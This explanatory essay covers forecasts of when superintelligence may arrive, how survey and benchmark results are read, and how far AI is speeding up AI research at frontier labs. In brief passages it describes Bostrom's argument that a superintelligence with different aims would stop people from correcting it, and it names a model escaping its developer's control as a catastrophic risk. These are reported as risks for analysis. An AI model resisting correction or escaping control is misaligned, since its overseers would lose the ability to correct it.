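# When Superintelligence Might Arrive, and Whether AI Is Being Sold Before Its Safety Is Understood

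## What do superintelligence, alignment and release mean in this debate?

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a hypothetical kind of AI that would be much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release stronger AI systems every few months, and many of the largest developers now aim to reach human-level AI within a decade. This work has led to linked disputes over when superintelligence might exist and whether it is reckless to keep building and selling stronger systems before anyone knows how to make them reliably safe. People in these disputes often use the same word for different things, and some of their disagreements disappear once they agree on definitions.

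### Origins

Both disputes are older than the AI companies. In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a lecture on automation, which the journal *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what its maker put into it, pointing to checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He worried that a machine that acts faster than people can follow may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing, when it is too late for criticism to help. He wrote that whoever starts such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He wanted human understanding of machines to keep pace with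 their performance, and he thought it naive to assume that the faster people put new powers to use, the better.

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the reason to expect a sudden jump. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one, ending in either utopia or human extermination. In his better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. That last step does not necessarily follow, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent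 machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Yet he opened the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom joined these two lines of thought in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called the difficulty of making sure that a system does what people want, when it can outthink them, the control problem. He argued that people have to solve it before they build a superintelligence, because one whose aims differed from people's would have a motive and the means to stop anyone from correcting it.

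### Levels of ability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most mental work. For example, a single system might keep a firm's accounts and draft its contracts, each about as well as a competent employee. Definitions vary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, sets the threshold at the performance of the median human on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's mission statement defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists that definition alongside a financial one. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that AGI would have arrived only when OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. If the reports are right, the date of AGI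 under that agreement would depend on prices and competition as well as on ability.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and treats AGI as a poor goalpost, because an AI system could threaten national security and still fail the test because it can't fold clothes. Skill at one task does not amount to general ability. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a scale on which a system is "competent" at a task if it outperforms more than 50% of people, "expert" above 90%, "virtuoso" above 99% and "superhuman" if it beats everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else.

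Forecasters also date two milestones from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines one of them, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), as existing roughly when an AI company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human team without AI. Such a company could leave all the development of its next model to AI, from choosing experiments to interpreting the results. The comparison leaves out mixed teams, so a company could meet the definition and still keep its researchers because people and AI together did better than AI alone.

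A SAR only needs to be good at AI research. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks and could automate white-collar work. For example, it would have to be better than the best tax lawyers at tax law and the best radiologists at reading scans.

Definitions of superintelligence also differ. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a superintelligence as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional. If the median professional scored 100 on some task and the best human 150, the threshold would be 250. Nobody has such a scale for mental work in general, so the definition indicates how large the gap is but can't be used as a test. Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with groups of people, so an AI that beat every individual expert could still fall short. Their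 superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend 10 years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish perhaps ten times sooner. A system that did a decade of an entire research field's work in one year would be an example.

Recursive self-improvement is the modern name for Good's mechanism, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. Developers already practise a weak form of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. In the full form, the AI would do the researchers' work too.

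### What "safe" could mean

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Wiener's bottle factory is an example of failure. Its owner programs it for maximum productivity, and it makes so many unsaleable bottles that he goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. An aligned factory would have slowed down or asked him what to do when the warehouse filled.

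"Alignment is solved" would mean that developers have a method that reliably gives a system the intended aims, even a system more capable than they are. "Safety is understood" means that developers can predict how a system will fail and can put an upper limit on the probability. Either can be true without the other. A model that reliably does what its user intends will also help a user who intends harm, and its developer may not know how often that will happen. A developer might also understand an unreliable model well enough to confine it to work where its worst mistake would do little harm, and could then give an honest estimate of the risk.

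"Nothing terrible has happened yet" is a weaker statement than either. If a model completes *n* independent tasks without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of catastrophe per task is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 such tasks, that limit is 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 catastrophes a day in a system that handles a million tasks daily. The calculation also assumes that future models and tasks will resemble past ones, which is in doubt as models get stronger.

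"Terrible" needs a threshold as well. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the most capable AI models, sets one for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, according to the text on the legal site CounselStack. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. Many smaller harms could add up without meeting this definition.

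### Who can use the model

Internal use means that a developer runs a model for its own work without offering it to outsiders. The model can do a great deal at this stage. Limited release gives access to a small group of chosen outsiders, so the developer has time to find faults before many people depend on the system. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists limited release as a safety measure. Public release means offering the model to consumers or businesses in general. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides access into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud, downloadable and fully open. The step to downloading matters most for safety, because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

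Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic's own account, note that the company's staff used its Mythos Preview model widely during the later stages of its development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) raises the possibility that some models may never be sold. Models inside a company can also have more power than the ones it sells. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), developers often run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to execute code on company servers, which a public chatbot cannot do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that internal models may also run with fewer safety constraints, but concedes that this is speculative because outsiders have so little information.

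Authors disagree about the definition of internal use. Most count a model as internally deployed only while it is exclusive to its developer. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also buy it. Under the narrower definition, a model stops counting as internally deployed when it goes on sale, although its riskiest work may continue inside the company. In SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to third parties, so a superintelligence used only by its developer would not count as deployed. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk does include a developer's own use.

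### Three dates

The quarrel over timing concerns three dates: when superintelligence exists, when the public can buy access to it, and when its safety is understood. Nobody can sell a system that does not exist, so only three orders are possible:

- Safety is understood, then superintelligence exists, then the public can buy it.
- Superintelligence exists, then its safety is understood, then the public can buy it.
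- Superintelligence exists, then the public can buy it, then its safety is understood.

Any of the dates may also never come. A company that waited to understand its superintelligence before selling it would protect its customers, but it would still run the system for months or years without knowing what it might do. According to Bostrom's argument, the decisive danger lies in that period.

The date on which superintelligence exists is also not clearly defined. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, observed in late 2026 that forecasters may be predicting when a particular capability appears, when it affects the physical world, or when human decisions no longer change the outcome. He added that recursive self-improvement has no exact starting moment.

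Two forecasters can therefore name different years without disagreeing. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. If another forecaster named 2032 for superintelligence in Genewein and colleagues' sense, both could believe that AI takes over AI research in 2027 and then needs five more years to outdo whole research fields. Wording can change the answer even within one survey. The AI Futures Project points out that AI academics polled in 2023 gave a median date for AGI of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" loosely enough to cover a SAR. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027, the same event Lifland and colleagues forecast, at somewhat under 50%, so he does disagree with them, though modestly.

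### The forecast and the moral claim

The forecast at the centre of the debate is that the public will be able to buy superintelligence before anyone understands its safety. The moral claim is that letting this happen is reckless, meaning that it exposes people to a grave risk without adequate justification. Trends in AI ability and companies' sales plans are evidence about the forecast, but they cannot settle the moral claim, which depends on how large the risk is, who bears it, and what else the developers could have done.

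The moral claim could be wrong even if the forecast is right. If developers could learn to make superintelligence safe only by releasing it in stages, or if a less careful rival would otherwise build it first, then releasing it before understanding how to make it safe might still be a developer's best choice. Whether either condition holds is disputed.

The moral claim could also be right even if the forecast is wrong. Governments might halt the work, or nobody might ever find out how to build a superintelligence. Selling one without understanding it would still be reckless, even if nobody ever does it. A company might also build a superintelligence and keep it for itself. The forecast would then be wrong, because the public could not buy the system, but the company's conduct might be just as reckless.

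Lifland and colleagues forecast when a SAR will arrive, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also judge that companies are not on track to align a SAR, and they urge the whole industry to pause. If the companies did pause, a SAR could arrive well after 2027 without proving the forecast wrong.

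## When do surveys and forecasting panels expect superintelligence?

Few surveys ask when superintelligence will exist. Most ask when AI will match or outperform people at their work. Three of the best-known recent answers are 2033, 2042 and 2050, which come from users of the forecasting website Metaculus, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, and a panel of experts. Each group used a different definition, so the dates do not all refer to the same event. To estimate a date for superintelligence from any of them, we would also need to know how long AI would take to advance from that level to superintelligence.

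All three are median years. A single forecaster's median year is the year by which they give the event a 50% chance of happening. Someone whose median is 2042 also gives a 50% chance that it happens later or never.

A group's median can be calculated in more than one way, and the methods can give different dates for the same answers. One method is to collect each member's 50% year and take the middle one. If three people answer 2030, 2040 and 2500, the median is 2040, whereas the average is 2190, which is far from all three answers. Another method is to average everyone's probabilities for each year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

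### An early poll that did ask

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. The poll defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean for the 50% question was 2081, because some respondents chose very late years, with any year up to 5000 allowed.

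Müller and Bostrom then asked how likely it is that, once HLMI exists, there will be a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within 30 years. So the typical respondent doubted a sudden jump but expected superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI.

The 75% depends heavily on who replied. Participants in the AGI conferences gave a median of 90%, and the most-cited authors gave 50%. The first group supplied 72 of the 170 replies and the second only 29. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises this imbalance. The date for HLMI depends less on who replied, since the medians of the four groups all fell between 2040 and 2050. But all four groups may share a bias. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that people who answer a survey about AGI almost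 certainly think already that AGI is worth discussing. The response rates are consistent with this, as 65% of the AGI group replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first round, says that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, which requires only typical performance in most professions. The AI Impacts definition also covers physical work, so an AI that outdid every scientist but couldn't repair a roof would not qualify.

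AI Impacts also asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For each version of the question, the table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Answers collected | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
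| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(Some accounts give 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 round.)

The dates in the two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. Differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigns the question versions at random.

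The wording of the questions may explain some of the gap. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, respondents who got the occupation version had to estimate, before answering it, when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who reads the words "every task". Respondents were told to consider only whether automation was feasible, so expected delays in adopting it should not account for the gap. The researchers behind the 2024 round say they don't know why the gap is so large, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that round.

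A subtler change of wording also changes the forecast date. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the year by which an event has a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers from 2023. Among respondents asked for a year, the median answer was a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. Among those asked for a probability, the median was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. The median forecast therefore gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by either 2043 or 2063, depending on which question was asked.

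The result also depends on how the answers are combined. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to the three points each respondent supplies, then averages the curves. The curves can distort individual answers. One respondent gave 90% for an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned that into 99.98%. Adamczewski found that better curves barely change the combined result, but his other choices matter more. When he merged the answers on tasks and occupations and used the median respondent instead of the average, the 50% year came out as 2073. He has little confidence that the median is the better choice, but he had a good reason not to average the years themselves. A few respondents gave such large numbers that the mean wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years.

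A single year also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's merged figures, the median respondent gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of respondents put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

Changes between rounds are more informative than the dates themselves, because the questions have stayed almost identical. Both forecast dates have moved earlier since 2022, HLMI by 17 years and full automation of occupations by 66. The comparison is imperfect because the largest shift in the HLMI date came between 2022 and 2023, when AI Impacts expanded its invitations from authors at two venues to authors at six.

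### The latest expert answers

The fourth round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its forecast of 2042 is based on answers researchers gave 21 months earlier, in December 2024. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, then removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff of frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because the survey draws its names from venues where those companies now publish less.

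The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a more recent survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its respondents include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For this panel, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, while costing no more than five times as much as the human labour.

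The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The chance of AGI by 2050 is the product of the two answers. An 80% chance that AGI comes this century, times a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes this century, gives 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065, so anyone who quotes 2050 as the date by which experts give AGI a 50% chance makes it sound nearer than the experts think it is.

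The 40% is only approximate, because the 80% and the 50% are medians across the panel and may come from different people. Suppose there are three panelists:

- Anna gives AGI a 100% chance this century and, if it comes, a 30% chance of arriving by 2050. Her overall chance for 2050 is 30%.
- Ben gives 80% and 80%, which makes 64%.
- Carla gives 40% and 50%, which makes 20%.

The median of their first answers is 80% and the median of their second answers is 50%, as in the real panel. But the median of their overall chances is 30%. To get the exact figure, the Institute would have to multiply each panelist's two answers together before taking the median.

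The question also required panelists to predict whether more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and that agreement might come some time after AGI itself. The Institute has had to correct its report on a similar question before. It first reported a 23% chance of a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose that scenario as the best match. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the wording after a critic objected. The definition of the milestone is also unsettled, since a footnote to the 2026 results describes it as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is closer to TED-AI than to AGI. A panelist with that definition in mind would have reason to give a later date.

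### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions into a continuously updated forecast. Its main question on AGI is when someone will publicly announce a single system that can pass a list of tests. One of them, according to the copy of the rules on Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is a two-hour conversation using text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine. A system could pass all the tests without being able to replace most workers.

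The Metaculus community's forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* has moved back and forth. It was January 2032 in December 2024 and April 2030 by February 2025. In October 2025 it was June 2033, with the middle half of the forecast running from 2028 to 2045. A copy on Longterm Wiki from February 2026 gives April 2033.

Metaculus has a second question with a lower bar, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In December 2024 the forecast was December 2026, two years away. In June 2026 it was June 2028, still two years away. Müller and Bostrom noticed a similar pattern with a longer horizon, in which AI predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead no matter when people make them.

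### Who answers

People who work at frontier companies expect much faster progress than other people. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, which published the study. They found that 91% of staff and 39% of the adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could by then handle at least four-fifths of their own current work. The staff may know more about what is coming, but they also chose to work at a company whose plans assume rapid progress, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap reflects better information.

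For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier companies. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, and those at the conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the other two.

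The AI Impacts surveys are weakened by low response rates, which were 21% in 2016, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey may have been biased toward alarm.

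Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitations did not mention risk and that the project pays people to take part, so that it hears from more than the enthusiasts. Only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. She also found a bias in the opposite direction, because researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI earlier. A fuller sample might therefore have produced an earlier date. Including the missing staff of frontier companies would probably also make the date earlier. Grace says readers should treat the results as rough estimates.

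### Track record

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI in 2042, but many of the same groups have also made predictions whose outcomes are now known. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about gold-level performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One such surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen.

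Other results suggest the same thing, however. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. A year later they said 2025, although AI could arguably already do it when they answered.

Most of the progress that the 2026 expert panel predicted for the rest of the year arrived within weeks. The survey asked for the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. When the survey opened, the longest that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median member of the public predicted 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The Institute had already written about an earlier round, in *What Experts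 and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

These results are weak evidence that the experts' AGI dates are too late. Benchmarks have fixed questions and clear answers, unlike most jobs, so AI could beat every benchmark forecast and still take decades to outperform professionals at their work. Metaculus forecasts suggest an error in the other direction. In December 2024 its users gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by September 2025, and by the following June they had moved their median to 2028.

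### Superintelligence itself

Few later surveys have asked, as Müller and Bostrom did, about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Impacts asked in 2023 how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI, and the median answer was 10%, the same as Müller and Bostrom's. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, criticises this answer as one of several that are inconsistent with each other. HLMI would already do every task better than human workers, including AI research, so an answer of 10% implies that its work would probably not make AI vastly better than humans within two years.

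The Forecasting Research Institute's main question is about AGI rather than superintelligence. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims of imminent superintelligence. They also found that about half the total variation in the forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half from disagreement between experts.

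The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers directly about superintelligence between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined superintelligence as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25. Another 5.9%, or about six people, said it already exists. Even if the 103 were a random sample of AI researchers, the 20.6% could be off by about eight percentage points in either direction. People also apply these terms loosely. In the same poll, 22.3% said AGI already exists, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, using a stricter definition five months earlier, had given 2050.

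## How fast is AI improving, and is AI itself the cause?

AI is improving exponentially at tasks that a computer can grade, and at Anthropic the pace has probably risen since late 2025. METR, which tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was the main reason. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted it. OpenAI and Google have also published figures on their own research work, where AI is much less reliable than on tests.

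### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. No single test was both easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025, so METR combined three sets of tasks. One had 66 software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Another, RE-Bench, had problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR put all the tasks on one scale of difficulty based on how long each takes a human expert.

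Each model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rates, as Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, describes. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On a curve through those two points, the model would reach 95% success only on tasks of about two minutes. So a five-hour time horizon doesn't mean we can rely on the model to finish five-hour jobs.

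In March 2023, GPT-4 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about 4 minutes. That task length rose to about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's upper limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of its hardest ones. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

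On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with eightfold under the earlier trend of doubling every four months.

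The models did much worse when the work needed judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of a researcher's job that the original time horizon left out.

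METR acknowledges other gaps in its original tasks. A computer can score every task, none involves working with or against other AI agents, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin also calls the people METR timed a very small and biased sample. If they were slower than typical professionals, every time horizon is too long. AI work can also pass tests and still be unusable. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

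### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The method assumes that every model has an ability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the difference:

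result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the results it has. This lets it compare two models that never took the same test, if other models took both, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a critique of AI forecasts, Naam gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. Anthropic computes its own version, AECI, which includes models it has not released. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has used AECI to estimate that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the relationship between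 score and time horizon still holds for models stronger than those used to establish it.

ECI can't measure anything its benchmarks leave out, and most of those benchmarks consist of questions with clear answers. A company can also raise its score by training its models for the kinds of questions in the benchmarks. When the strongest models answer almost everything correctly, the difference between their scores depends on a few hard questions.

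### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Time horizons and ECI describe the models a company's research produces. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines whether AI was speeding up the research itself. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

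METR saw results for three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three were better than any model the public had seen.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, which also considered evidence it couldn't publish, judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

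The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of analysis method. When METR varied the method, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A 1.1-fold increase would hardly be noticeable, but Rodriguez reports that nearly every version of the analysis gave a figure of around two.

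Mowshowitz writes that, from the public models alone, we could still argue that Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Anthropic had estimated an increase of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Outsiders can't test those models, so they have to trust Anthropic's scores.

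### Did the pace really double?

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the same scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that Ord gets an increase of only about 1.4 after allowing for that jump. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but this doesn't fully answer Ord, because a company can keep its average compute growth steady and still use an unusual amount on one model. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence it couldn't publish, not on the test scores. He may be right, but readers can't check that evidence.

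Anthropic may also have been catching up. If a company is a year behind its rivals and draws level over the next year, it makes two years' progress in one while the frontier moves at its usual speed. Naam thinks this explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's figures give him some support, since the increase falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. But METR offers another possible explanation, that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, in which case its older models would have been better than their scores suggested. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced after checking it against public data.

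Commercial growth is weaker evidence of faster progress. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up simply because Anthropic made up a larger share of the revenue.

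Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that much of the speed-up apparently came from companies increasing their spending and other inputs more quickly. They did not settle how much AI itself contributed. Their finding is compatible with METR's on compute, since companies pay for staff, data and experiments as well as training runs. Spending on AI agents is hard to classify because the agents are an input that companies buy, but if they speed up research, AI is also the cause.

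Considering these objections, an increase between 1.4 and 2 seems more likely than no increase. The estimate has changed the minds of some people who expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had predicted an increase of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, says he was seriously wrong.

### How much of the increase is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by about 80%. If Ord is right that the pace has risen by only 40%, AI alone would have raised it by about 32%. So people who agree on METR's 80% can still disagree widely about how much AI is speeding up research.

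METR reached this figure partly by ruling out other causes. It thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Rodriguez adds that the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. However, METR believes causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. If so, the timing is weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

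In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, staff using the company's strongest internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR called these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

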